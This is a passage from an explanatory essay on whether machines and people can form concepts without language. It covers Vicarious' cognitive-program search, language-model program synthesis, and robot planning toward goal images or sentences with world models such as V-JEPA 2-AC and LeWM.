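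One study suggests that language might help with the red cups. In *Linking language and categorization* (2013), Lupyan and Mirman asked 12 people with aphasia and 12 without it to pick out pictured objects that met a criterion. Those with aphasia had little extra trouble with categories such as farm animals, whose members have a lot in common, but did worse when the objects shared only one or a few features, such as being green. The more trouble they had naming things, the worse they did. "Red" is this kind of category, and someone who can't hold on to the word may find it harder to ignore the cups' other features. But the criterion was given in words, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with two photographs.

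All these adults had language while they were forming their concepts. According to Reboul, Varley acknowledged that studies of such patients can't show whether people need language to develop these abilities. People might need language to develop them but not to keep them.

Deaf adults who grew up without access to any established spoken or signed language are more informative on this point. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied some of them in Nicaragua for *Number without a language model*. These adults had jobs, handled money and communicated with gestures they had invented, but they could not reliably match the number of objects in one set to another when the sets had more than three. They could presumably easily see that cups had moved from a counter to a tray, but if the pictures showed exactly six cups on the tray, they might put out five or seven.

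## How can two pictures be turned into a program?

If a machine stores its concepts in a readable form, researchers can read the steps that lead it from two pictures to a rule, which they can't do with an infant or an ape. Vicarious' language-free robot system, which George and three colleagues presented in *Science Robotics* in 2019, stored each concept as a short program.

The system worked on a simpler version of George's kitchen puzzle. It received a few picture pairs that showed the same change, and had to find a program that turned every start picture into its end picture. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call the result a *cognitive program*, because its steps are looking, attending, imagining and moving rather than arithmetic.

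### A computer with an eye and a hand

These programs run on a *visual cognitive computer*, a piece of software with a simulated eye and hand. Its world is a tabletop with flat coloured shapes. The hand can slide a shape across the table, and the shape stops when it hits another shape or the edge.

The vision system finds the shapes in a picture and records the size, horizontal position, vertical position, shape and colour of each. It recognises six shapes, such as squares and stars, and four colours. It can also work in reverse, drawing a shape that isn't in the picture. A dynamics model predicts where a moving shape will stop. An attention controller can restrict a program to shapes of one kind or colour. The gaze is a point on the table that the program can move.

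The computer also has several working memories. One lists the objects in order of their distance from the gaze, another lists colours, and a third records where the gaze has been. The "imagination blackboard" holds a sketch of the scene, in which the computer can try out a program without touching anything. This resembles Barsalou's proposal that people think by re-running perception. The researchers describe their programs as a working version of image schemas.

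Programs control these parts through 24 primitive instructions, five of which take an argument, such as the colour to attend to. Each memory serves only certain instructions, so unlike on an ordinary computer, a program doesn't have to specify where to store a result. This gives the search fewer choices where it could go wrong.

### A program that uses the gaze as a memory

Suppose two objects are on a tabletop. The one nearer the centre should move to the upper left corner, and the other should move to where the first one was. *A Model of Fast Concept Inference with Object-Factorized Cognitive Programs* (Sawyer, Lázaro-Gredilla and George, 2020) includes a program for this task. The explanations in the table draw on *Method and system for machine concept understanding* (2023), a patent for the system.

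| Line | Instruction | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | scene_parse | The vision system lists the objects, starting with the one nearest the gaze, which begins at the centre |
| 2 | top_down_attend | Attention goes to the first object on the list |
| 3 | fixate_object | The gaze moves to that object |
| 4 | move_hand_to_object | The hand moves there too |
| 5 | grab_object | The hand grips the object |
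| 6 | move_hand_up | The object slides to the top edge |
| 7 | move_hand_left | It slides left into the corner |
| 8 | release_object | The hand lets go |
| 9 | next_object | The computer moves on to the second object on the list |
| 10 | top_down_attend | Attention goes to that object |
| 11 | move_hand_to_object | The hand moves to it |
| 12 | grab_object | The hand grips it |
| 13 | move_hand_to_fixation | The hand carries it to the point where the gaze still rests |

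The hand can find the object without line 3, but that line is needed later. By line 13 the first object is gone, and only the gaze still marks where it was, much as a finger keeps a reader's place in a book.

A person wrote this program as a reference solution, but the search found the same trick for a nearly identical concept, in which the central object moves to the right edge. The system gets no information from the instructions' names, so the search had to find by trial and error that the gaze can store a location.

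The search also found a program that moves the leftmost object, although no instruction means "leftmost". The program relies on the order of the object list. When the gaze is on the left, the first object on the list is usually the leftmost one. This only approximates the concept, because if the gaze rests halfway up the left edge, an object in the top left corner may be farther from the gaze than an object slightly to the right of the gaze.

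Another program arranges small circles into a ring by pushing them against an imagined big circle, which appears in neither picture. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues point out that a demonstration would be a poor way to teach this, since it is hard to tell from the half-finished stages that the circles will form a ring.

A rule that applies to every red object needs a loop. The program sets attention to red and repeats the same steps for each red object, so it works whether there are three or five. It also leaves blue objects where they are, because the search rejects any program whose final picture has something out of place.

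### Searching for the right program

With 24 instructions, there are 24^13, or about 9 × 10^17, possible sequences of 13 instructions. The researchers' software could search a million programs in about ten minutes on one processor core, so trying them all would take around 17 million years. The search therefore has to start with the most promising sequences.

It ranks programs with a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each instruction depends only on the one before it:

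log p(*x*) = log p(*x*₁) + Σ log p(*x*ᵢ₊₁ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *x* is a program, *x*₁ is its first instruction, and p(*x*ᵢ₊₁ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that instruction *x*ᵢ₊₁ follows instruction *x*ᵢ. For example, grabbing an object is a likely step after moving the hand to it. The search tries programs roughly from most to least probable.

For example, if scene_parse always comes first and each of the other 12 steps in the program above has a probability of one half, the whole program has a probability of 1 in 4,096. The probabilities of all 13-instruction programs add up to at most 1, so no more than 4,096 of them can be at least as probable as this one.

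The system learns the probabilities from its own successes. It begins with a brute-force search that finds only the simplest programs, and counts how often each instruction follows every other. It then uses those counts to search for longer programs, adds any it finds to the earlier ones, and counts again. It adds a small constant to every count so that combinations it hasn't seen remain possible. If a sequence of instructions appears often enough, the system can also make it a *subroutine*, a single new instruction that stands for the sequence.

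The system shortens the search in two other ways. If a program includes an impossible step, such as releasing an object before grabbing one, the system discards it along with every longer program that begins the same way. Neural networks also predict arguments from the pictures. If a yellow patch has replaced a green one, "yellow" is a good guess for the colour to fill in.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues didn't have to label pictures to train these networks. They listed all valid programs of up to six instructions, removed the uninformative ones, and ran each of the rest to produce ten examples. The networks predict arguments for three of the five instructions that take them. They can't predict where the gaze should go, because the two pictures don't reveal it, but a teacher can supply that by pointing.

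### What the system learned

The researchers tested the system on 546 concepts, for which they had written programs of 4 to 23 instructions by hand. With a budget of 1 million programs, a model that knew only how common each instruction was found no new concepts, or seven if it could use subroutines. The Markov chain found 525. Subroutines made little difference once the system had the chain, but argument prediction and pointing mattered a great deal:

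| Addition | Search budget | Concepts found without it | Concepts found with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argument prediction and subroutines | 1 million | 150 | 526 |
| A teacher who points | 0.4 million | 148 | 524 |

The numbers fall near either 150 or 525, probably because each round of search depends on the one before. If the system finds too few programs early, it never learns the probabilities it needs to find the longer ones. Pointing had its largest effect at this small budget, so it seems to reduce the search needed rather than make new concepts possible.

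The best combination found 535 concepts. The journal article gives the budget as 1 million programs, while the preprint and the post by Vicarious give 3 million. The article and the preprint agree that 0.5 million was enough for 526 concepts, so the discrepancy affects only the number of programs needed to find the last nine.

For the concepts found in the first round, the gains from extra examples levelled off after about five. With fewer, the system could learn the wrong thing. In one case it had to move the yellow triangle to the middle. In the first two examples the yellow triangle also happened to be the triangle nearest the centre, so a program that moved the nearest triangle, whatever its colour, worked too. With three examples the system still settled on a wrong program, and with four it found the right one. (The preprint describes the triangle as black.)

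The design of the computer may have made this mistake more likely. The gaze starts at the centre and the object list starts with whatever is nearest, so a program needs an extra instruction for "yellow" but not for "nearest the centre". Like the priors in the earlier example of the red cups, the Markov chain therefore favours rules that are short in this particular set of instructions. A person who finds colour more striking than position would probably make a different mistake.

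The researchers then tested each program on 50 new pictures with different backgrounds and different numbers and kinds of object, and every program succeeded on all of them. This is good evidence that the programs were correct and the vision system was reliable, though the programs don't use the background, so changing it could only have caused failures through errors in the vision system.

Two real robots also carried out five of the concepts with foam blocks, fruit and household items. A UR5 succeeded in more than 90% of trials, and an ageing Baxter with a blurry camera succeeded in about 70%. Most failures came from poor grips. These percentages measure how well the robots handled objects rather than how well they interpreted the pictures, because the researchers arranged each table so that the program would give the right result when run in imagination.

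The robots also sorted lemons from limes by moving yellow objects to the left and green ones to the right. The system couldn't learn this as a single concept. People therefore split it into two, which is part of understanding a pair of pictures, and ran the two programs one after the other.

### Solving one object at a time

The original search used the end picture only to check finished programs. A program that put two of three objects in the right place counted as a failure, just like one that moved nothing. Sawyer and colleagues instead gave credit for individual objects. As soon as a program puts at least one new object in the right place in every example, the search keeps it and tries to extend it.

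This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. With *N* instructions and a program of *L* steps, brute force takes on the order of *N*^*L* attempts. If the task involves *k* objects that can be handled independently, it takes about *k* × *N*^(*L*/*k*). With 24 instructions, 12 steps and two objects, the number falls from about 4 × 10^16 to about 400 million.

Objects aren't always independent. In the program with the gaze, lines 1, 2 and 4 to 8 are enough to get the first object into the corner, so the search could keep a version without line 3. That version would have no record of where the second object should go. Sawyer and colleagues solve this by also trying small edits to the program so far, which insert, delete or change one instruction, or swap two. These edits can put line 3 back, or add a loop around steps that already work for one object.

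The new search found 534 concepts with a budget of 4,000 programs. The old search found 526 with a budget of 0.5 million, according to the original paper, so the new budget is 125 times smaller. Sawyer and colleagues give the old budget as 3 million, which overstates the reduction as 750-fold. The median time for a concept fell from 30 minutes to one. To speed up testing, Sawyer and colleagues also ruled out every pair of consecutive instructions that none of the 546 solutions needed. They meant this to stand in for what the Markov chain would have learned over several rounds, but it requires knowing the solutions.

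The system left a partial program in each of the 12 remaining failures, which helps show what went wrong. In six of them, the search mistook one object for another. One of these used the concept in the table above, with two identical red squares as the objects. There was still a red square in the middle after the change, so the search treated it as the original square and never moved it. A person looking at that pair of pictures would probably also think the square had stayed in place. Identical cups would cause the same error in the kitchen.

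Two more failures came from doing the steps in the wrong order. The green object had to touch the red one, which then had to turn yellow. Painting takes fewer instructions than moving, so the search painted the red object first and could then no longer find it by colour. The infants who had trouble when a push came before the smasher faced a similar demand, because the first change altered the conditions for the second. The other four failures came from bad argument predictions and programs too long for the budget.

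### Did it form concepts or only combine them?

The strongest doubt about the system is how much was built into it before it was given any pictures. According to Vicarious' post, the system's makers defined the elementary operations in advance, and the six shapes and four colours were also fixed. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues assumed that the vision system and the model of the dynamics had already been learned, as in their earlier work. They refined the instruction set partly by considering how briefly and completely it could express programs. Since they had also written a solution for every concept, the score of 535 out of 546 shows how good the search is at finding programs, but not whether the instructions would suffice for concepts that somebody else chose.

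The system didn't form the concept "red". It did form "leftmost", or something close to it, and "the place where the first object was", both from instructions that mean neither. Fodor would not consider it a defect to start with some simple concepts, because he thinks every learner has to. Infants may also start with some knowledge of objects. The objection is more serious when the system needs new simple concepts. Kitchen tasks require "cup", "tray", "inside" and "clean", and adding each by hand is close to the programming that the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

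The limitation is clearest with size. The vision system records how big each object is, but the instructions pick out objects by colour, shape and position, so there seems to be no straightforward program for "move the largest one". In Block's terms, the system perceives size without having a concept of it, because it can't use size to decide anything, however many picture pairs it is given.

The system does fairly well on the other tests from the philosophical debate, within its small world. Its instructions recombine freely, as Evans and Camp require, and it can use things that are no longer there or never were, such as a vacated spot or an imagined circle. Its preprint also argues that the system can check whether a concept applies by running the program on the first picture and comparing the result with the second. A program can therefore be used both to detect a concept and to bring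 it about, the two parts of Vicarious' own test. Negation is harder because attention selects one colour at a time, so the obvious way to move everything that isn't blue is to go through red, green and yellow separately.

The system can fairly be described as forming complex concepts, without language, from simple ones that people gave it. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn some of the instructions by interacting with its surroundings, and that properties such as width could become programs. Either would answer the objection, but neither was part of this system.

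### Programs written by language models

Since then, researchers have increasingly replaced hand-made instruction sets with language models. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) reports that early systems mostly used small special-purpose languages to keep the search manageable, while newer ones often have a language model write programs in a general language such as Python. This removes the limit of 24 instructions. It also means the concepts may come from text.

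*BlenderGym* (2025) tests something close to George's puzzle. A vision-language model sees a start picture and a goal picture of a computer-generated scene, along with the Python script that produced the first. It lists up to five changes in words, and a second model edits the script to make them. *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) uses a loop, because even strong models have trouble writing accurate code for a complex scene in one attempt. Its agent writes code, renders the scene, looks at it from different angles, finds the biggest mismatch with the goal and tries again. Like Sawyer's search, it learns from partial success. Both methods only have to reproduce a particular picture, so neither needs to find a rule that would work in another kitchen.

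*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (November 2026) does ask for a general rule. It gives a language model pairs of input and output grids, as in the ARC puzzles, and has it write a program in a special-purpose language that turns each input into its output. This is the problem Vicarious set, with a language model in place of the Markov chain. The prompt also explains each instruction in that language in words, and can include a person's description of the rule.

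In some other systems, words come before the program. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) deals with puzzles where the solver must find the concept that separates two groups of pictures. A model receives a prompt naming a concept and writes Python code to recognise it. If the code sorts some pictures wrongly, the model is given the number of errors and revises the code. The resulting program may well be useful, but the system didn't arrive at the concept by writing it.

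Search hasn't disappeared. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) searches through programs that a grammar allows and ranks them first by accuracy:

Acc(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*p*(*I*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]

This is the share of the *n* pictures *I*ᵢ for which program *p* gives the correct label *y*ᵢ. If two programs are equally accurate, the more probable one is chosen. A program that gets nine pictures out of ten right can be chosen if nothing does better, whereas Vicarious' search accepted only programs that solved every example. This tolerance is useful with real photographs, where the vision system will sometimes make mistakes. However, the vision system is a vision-language model, so the search's building blocks involve language even if the search itself may not.

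The method in Borys and Stepanova (2026), *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, is closer to a system without language. Given some background knowledge, it searches for logical rules that explain a demonstration, and it builds more complex rules from simple ones it has already learned. In a simulated block-building task, the rules carried over to harder problems with unfamiliar objects, which the researchers call preliminary evidence. As with Vicarious' system, there is still the question of where the background knowledge comes from.

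Language models now write programs for real robots at several levels. *Representation-Guided Generation and Integration of Executable Programs for Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier systems, such as Code as Policies, in which a model combines perception and action tools that people supply. It aims to have programs handle the visual processing and the planning as well. Zandonati and colleagues, whose method infers intent from a few demonstrations, report programs for tasks much like the one with the red cups. One program puts each block in the bowl of the same colour and the leftover blocks in another container. Another puts fruit in a bowl, then stands utensils upright in a pot. Both worked with new objects in new layouts.

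These programs cover far more of a kitchen than Vicarious' did, but they are weak evidence about concepts without language. Researchers could measure how much language contributes by giving the instructions meaningless names and removing their descriptions. Vicarious' search would find the same programs, since it never used the names. A language model would probably do worse, and the size of the drop would show how much it relied on what it had read.

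## Can an agent plan towards a picture of the goal?

Vicarious' system needed a rule before it could act, but an agent with a photograph of its own kitchen in the desired state doesn't. It only has to find actions that would make the kitchen look like the photograph. Nobody has to supply instructions for colours and shapes, and the agent doesn't need to know any words. Several groups have built robots that work this way, with moderate success. Their main weakness is that a photograph doesn't show which of its contents are part of the goal.

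### How the planning works

The agent needs an *encoder*, which is a network that turns pictures into embeddings, and a world model that predicts how actions change those embeddings. It encodes the goal photograph and the current view from its camera. It then predicts where different series of actions would lead and picks the series whose predicted end is nearest the goal. It carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. Replanning limits the damage from bad predictions, since errors grow with each step the world model predicts ahead.

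The cost of a series of actions is the distance ‖*ẑ* − enc(*o*)‖ introduced earlier, where *ẑ* is the predicted embedding after the last action. The world model predicts *ẑ* one step at a time, starting each prediction from the previous one. Some systems add up the absolute differences between the numbers in the two embeddings, and others add up the squared differences. Either way, a cost of zero means the agent expects a view with the same embedding as the photograph.

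No agent can check every possible series of actions. Most of these systems use the *cross-entropy method*, which starts from random guesses and narrows them down:

1. Set up a bell curve for each number in each action, usually centred on zero.
2. Draw a few hundred series of actions from these curves.
3. Predict the end of each series with the world model and calculate its cost.
4. Keep the few series with the lowest costs.
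5. Move the centre of each curve to the average of those few, and set its width to match their spread.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several times, then use the final centres as the plan.

Suppose a cup has to move three squares to the right, and the first six guesses are −5, −2, 0, 1, 4 and 6 squares. The best two are 4, which misses by one square, and 1, which misses by two. Their average is 2.5 and their spread is 1.5, so the next guesses will cluster around 2.5, which is close to the correct answer of 3.

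This works well if some of the early guesses are roughly right, but it works badly for a task such as reaching for a cup, gripping it, lifting it and carrying it to a tray, because random movements will almost never include all four steps in the right order.

### A nudged cup

Planning towards a picture can go wrong even if the predictions are perfect. Suppose the state is three numbers: how far the red cup has moved to the right, how far it has moved back, and how far the blue cup has moved. The kitchen starts at (0, 0, 0). You want the red cup on the tray, three squares to the right and one back. But while you were preparing the photograph, someone nudged the blue cup two squares, so the goal in the photograph is (3, 1, 2).

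The agent is choosing between two actions. One slides the red cup three squares to the right and ends at (3, 0, 0), at a distance of √(0² + 1² + 2²), or about 2.24, from the goal. The other does the same but also pushes the blue cup, and ends at (3, 0, 2), at a distance of 1. The agent therefore chooses the second action, even though nobody wanted the blue cup to move.

| Predicted end | Distance to the photograph, (3, 1, 2) | Distance if the blue cup should stay put, (3, 1, 0) |
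| --- | --- | --- |
| Red cup nearly right, blue cup untouched: (3, 0, 0) | 2.24 | 1 |
| Red cup nearly right, blue cup moved: (3, 0, 2) | 1 | 2.24 |
| Red cup exactly right, blue cup untouched: (3, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying. Doing exactly what you wanted has a cost of 2, so the agent would choose to leave the red cup slightly out of place and move the blue one as well. With the rule "move the red cup and leave everything else", the goal becomes (3, 1, 0), and the costs of the first two actions swap.

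Adding a photograph of the start wouldn't solve the problem, because the blue cup also moved between the two photographs. A second pair of photographs in which the cup stayed still would suggest that the nudge was an accident, but an agent that only measures its distance to one photograph can't use that evidence. The agent needs a way to divide the scene into what should change, what should stay the same and what doesn't matter. Concepts such as "red" and "cup" provide one, although the agent would still have to decide which unmentioned side effects are acceptable.

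The agent would also need concepts to use a photograph of somebody else's kitchen. The different walls and cupboards might matter little, since they would add about the same penalty to every plan, but the cups in the photograph would still be positioned for the other kitchen.

### From forward models to goal images

The idea of predicting the results of one's own movements is much older than these networks. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to *forward models* in research on motor control, which estimate the physical and sensory consequences of a command to the muscles. Dyna, a system from the early 1990s, combined learning such a model with planning and acting. In 2017, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine had a robot plan by predicting video, with a goal that specified where chosen pixels should end up. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised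 the term "world model" the following year. PlaNet (2019) planned with embeddings instead of pixels, but it needed a reward, a score that measures success at a particular task. A goal image removes that requirement, so one world model can serve many tasks.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, did this with a ready-made encoder, DINOv2, which had learned to represent images without captions. They trained only the world model, using recordings of actions and their results in simulated environments, which included mazes, a block to push, a rope and a heap of loose particles. The recordings didn't have to show the task done well. On the hardest tasks, the system improved on the success of earlier world models by 45% on average. The cross-entropy method found better plans than gradient descent, which adjusts the actions little by little to bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal.

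### What V-JEPA 2-AC learned and what it could do

Assran and colleagues applied the method to real robot arms. First they trained an encoder with 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. Predicting embeddings instead of pixels lets a network ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

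The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a world model with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action was a list of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opened. The clips included failures, and the training data had no labels for the task or whether it succeeded.

Neither stage used captions or instructions, so the robot had no way to connect words with what it saw. Language may still have had an indirect influence, because the researchers selected much of the video for its resemblance to existing collections of clips, some of which were built around named actions.

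They tested it on two arms in labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each lab. For comparison, they tested Octo, a network that imitates recorded demonstrations and can take a goal image as input. The table gives the average success rate over the two labs.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
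| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a robot with so little practice, in rooms it had never seen. But the robot did much better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, which is odd because the longer task includes grasping. With only 20 trials of each, some of the difference may be chance. The rest probably comes from the help the robot received with the longer task.

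For grasping, the robot got one goal photograph. For picking and placing, it got three: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It planned towards these in turn for four, ten and four steps, on a fixed schedule. The robot needed these sub-goals because it looked only one action ahead. If the final photograph shows the arm beside a cup on the tray, moving the empty arm towards the tray immediately makes the view more like the photograph, while going back for the cup makes it less like it. The photographs therefore gave the robot the most important part of the plan, that it has to grasp the cup before carrying it.

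Planning was also slow. Before each action, the robot considered 800 possible actions in each of ten rounds. This took 16 seconds, or nearly five minutes over the 18 steps of picking and placing. Planning with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many possible actions to consider, and it never succeeded at picking and placing. V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to camera position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

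### Cheaper planning and fewer sub-goals

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation needed for planning. Its system, LeWM, has only 15 million parameters and learns the encoder and the world model together from raw pixels in a few hours on one graphics processor. Training the two together is risky because the encoder can *collapse*, meaning that it gives every picture almost the same embedding. The next embedding is then easy to predict, but every plan appears to end close to the goal, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. LeWM prevents this with a second training objective that keeps the embeddings spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

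LeWM plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did better than DINO-WM at pushing a block and moving a two-jointed arm, but slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. It also did worse in the simplest environment, where an agent only had to go from one room to another. Maes and colleagues suggest that the second objective spreads the embeddings over more dimensions than such a simple world needs.

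LeWM was also given a version of the violation-of-expectation test used with infants, with surprise measured as the gap between what the world model predicted and what happened. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a new place. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. Infants in Wilcox's experiments also noticed changes of shape at a much younger age than changes of colour. LeWM's small response to the colour change doesn't prove that the embedding lacks colour, but a planner that gives colour little weight might treat a blue cup as a match for the red one in the photograph.

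Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tried to do without sub-goals. They kept the general design of V-JEPA 2-AC but trained much larger world models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They also trained the models to predict up to ten steps ahead from their own predictions, instead of two. Given only a photograph of the final state as its goal, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% to lift one, and 27% to pick one up and place it. The last figure is well below V-JEPA 2-AC's 65% to 80% with sub-goals. The set-ups differed too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that V-JEPA 2-AC's success depended heavily on the extra photographs.

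One of their simulated tasks isolates what George's pictures require. The arm had to push an object and return to where it began, so the start and goal pictures differed only in where the object was. At first, almost any useful movement made the view less like the goal, because the arm had to leave its starting position. No model of any size succeeded until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, and Zholus and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the object merely moved towards its target. So an agent can plan towards a picture when the change requires a detour, but barely, and only after a great deal of training.

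Another way to avoid supplying sub-goal photographs is to have the robot generate the pictures itself. *Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to produce a series of pictures leading from the present view to the goal photograph, closely spaced at first and further apart later. A second network turns the series into movements. The robot also learns from practice by treating whatever state it reached as its goal, so every attempt becomes a correct example of how to reach some state. On difficult tasks unlike those in its training, this raised its success rate from 30% to 90% within minutes. The system takes no instructions in words, but it was built on a video model designed to follow them, so its earlier training may have involved language.

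### The distance can also count an object too little

In the example with the nudged cup, the agent gave the blue cup too much weight. With a real embedding, an agent also often gives an object too little weight. V-JEPA 2-AC divides a picture into 256 patches and measures the distance to the goal as the average difference across all of them. A small object covers only a few patches, so knocking it over hardly changes the distance.

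*ForeSay* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. A simulated robot arm already holding an object had to drop it into a basket without disturbing the basket or anything else. A placement counted as safe only if no other object moved more than a centimetre or turned more than 15 degrees. Every version of the planner knew exactly where to release the object, so the goal photograph was useful mainly for showing how everything else should look. When the planner used the ordinary distance between embeddings, only 35.6% of 264 trials ended in a safe placement.

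The researchers wanted to know whether the world model had failed to predict the collisions or had predicted them with too little effect on the overall distance. The obstacles typically covered about seven of the picture's 256 patches. Measuring the distance over those patches alone separated actions that would hit an obstacle from actions that wouldn't more accurately, raising the score from 0.57 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictions therefore contained at least some information about the collisions, but averaging over the whole picture had diluted it.

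The researchers then added a small network that converts V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions into the embeddings of SigLIP, a model trained on images and text together. With the same goal photograph and predictions, safe placements rose to 70.1%. Perhaps SigLIP had learned from captions to represent the things people mention, such as objects and how they are arranged. We can't tell from this experiment, because the researchers didn't try the embeddings of a model that had never learned from text. The benefit also varied with chance differences in training. In a second test, three versions of the small network produced between 137 and 202 safe placements out of 264, compared with 97 for the ordinary distance.

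An object's weight in the ordinary distance depends on how much of the picture it fills and how much it changes the embedding, and neither has much to do with the task. A better encoder may help on average, but its embedding of a picture will be the same whether or not the task is about the red cup.

### Planning towards a sentence

*Grounded World Model* keeps the planning loop but compares each predicted future with a sentence. It starts from a model that people use to search for videos by typing a description. This model gives a video and a matching description similar embeddings. The researchers froze it and trained a world model to predict how it would represent the video that follows an action. The cost is then

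*C* = −cos(*z*_future, *z*_instruction)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The planner chooses the action whose predicted video best fits the instruction.

The world model learned only from videos and the matching robot movements, without language labels. In simulation, it had to put the right cube on the right picture, following instructions that required some general knowledge, for example about food, animals or landmarks. It solved 87% of 288 tasks with new instructions and new pictures. Ten robot policies that turn images and instructions directly into movements, trained on the same demonstrations, averaged 22%, and the best reached 47%. They had managed 90% on the training tasks. In the new scenes they still moved well, but they chose the wrong cube or destination.

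This was a test of understanding instructions rather than of movement. The planner chose among 12 demonstrated motions, which always included the right one, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. Without the world model's predictions, the planner scored 9%.

The result also doesn't show that the robot could have done this without language, because its frozen encoder had already learned from text. To simulate perfect predictions from the world model, the researchers gave the planner the real future videos. It solved 93% of the new tasks. With a smaller version of the same encoder it solved 33%, and with a different kind of video encoder it solved none. So the knowledge that connected the instructions with the scenes came from the encoder, while the world model made the predictions.

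Describing the goal in a sentence worked well for the problem of the nudged cup. In one simulated test, the robot was told to push one of three cubes, identified by its colour. It moved the correct cube by at least three centimetres in 153 of 300 trials, and never moved either of the others. In another simulated test, of picking and placing, the robot completed all 70 trials. V-JEPA 2-AC, which was given a photograph of the goal and chose from the same possible movements, completed only 25. In all 45 failures it went for the wrong object or destination. On a real arm, the sentence-guided system completed 55 of 60 separate picking and placing tasks.

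A sentence can be a poor guide to small movements, though, because the match between words and pictures is noisy. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out that goal images give an agent precise guidance when it is close to the goal, but hardly any when it is far away. Their system therefore turns a sentence into a series of sub-goal embeddings for different stages of the task and plans towards those. It predicts them again after every action, in case the situation has changed. It did better than planners that use goal images, especially on long, winding routes around hazards. It also did better than planners that directly scored how well each state fitted the sentence, including one that could predict the results of its actions perfectly.

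### Matching a sentence to a change

*Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Vivek Myers and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to George's task because its method, GRIF, represents the change between two pictures. The instruction "Put the red cup on the tray" describes how the final photograph differs from the first. It doesn't describe the final photograph itself very well, since that also shows a kettle, a window and a blue cup.

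GRIF has one encoder that takes a start image and a goal image, and another that takes a sentence. During training, the two encoders learn to give similar embeddings to a pair of images and the sentence that describes the change between them, and different embeddings to pairs and sentences that don't match. A single policy, the network that controls the robot, accepts either embedding as its instruction. GRIF can use the first and last images of many recordings without descriptions to learn how to move the robot, and it needs far fewer recordings with descriptions to learn what the words refer to.

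Training on sentences could also help the robot ignore accidents. People who describe a recording usually mention the cup that somebody moved on purpose and leave out the one that somebody nudged, so training an encoder to match their descriptions would tend to make it give the nudge little weight. The robot would be learning what matters from language, even if it received its instruction as a pair of pictures. GRIF also started from CLIP, an earlier model trained on images and captions, so it doesn't test what a robot can learn from pictures alone.

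The embedding of a change could, in principle, carry over to a different kitchen better than the embedding of a goal photograph, because it can leave out the parts of the room that stayed the same. But the training doesn't force it to leave out distances and directions, which may be wrong for the new kitchen.

### Robots that read picture manuals

Furniture manuals avoid some of the problems of goal photographs. They show a series of intermediate states, leave out the background, and use arrows and enlarged details to mark what matters. But a robot can't simply match its view to such a drawing, because the drawing looks very different from the real parts.

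*Manual2Skill* (2025), by Chenrui Tie and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to turn the manual into a tree that records which parts join to make each larger piece. For each step, another network estimates how the real parts should be positioned relative to each other, and a planner works out the movements. The system assembled several pieces of IKEA furniture. A successor, *Manual2Skill++*, also represents the connections between parts, because the robot has to fasten a leg as well as put it in the right place.

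These robots can take an instruction from a picture of other objects and apply it to the ones in front of them, which a planner with a goal photograph can't do. They do this by turning the pictures into a structure of parts and relations, much as Vicarious' system turned pictures into a program. Although the manual may have no words, the model that processes it was trained on a vast amount of text.

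### What each kind of instruction conveys badly

Zhou, Chen and colleagues argue that language often lacks the detail needed for fine manipulation, such as the precise arrangement of several objects, while a photograph shows it directly. A photograph also doesn't depend on the robot's vocabulary. Zholus and colleagues compared their image-guided robot with two robots that take written instructions. The better of those two at picking and placing succeeded in 53% of trials, about twice the image-guided robot's rate, but it never succeeded at lifting an object. They suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its training data. The image-guided robot, which needed no word for the task, lifted the object half the time.

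However, somebody has to produce the photograph. For their experiments, Zholus and colleagues put the object into the robot's gripper by hand and moved the arm through the task to record the end state. In a real kitchen, anyone who did that would already have done most of the work. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) adds that a goal image may give an agent information it wouldn't otherwise have. For example, if a photograph shows where the tray is, the agent doesn't have to look for it, and the test will overstate what the agent can do.

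Pictures are also bad at expressing generality. A photograph can't show that the task applies only to clean cups, whereas a sentence can do this in a few words. But "put the cups on the tray" doesn't specify whether the handles should face the same way, and a sentence that gave every angle would be tedious to write and hard to follow.

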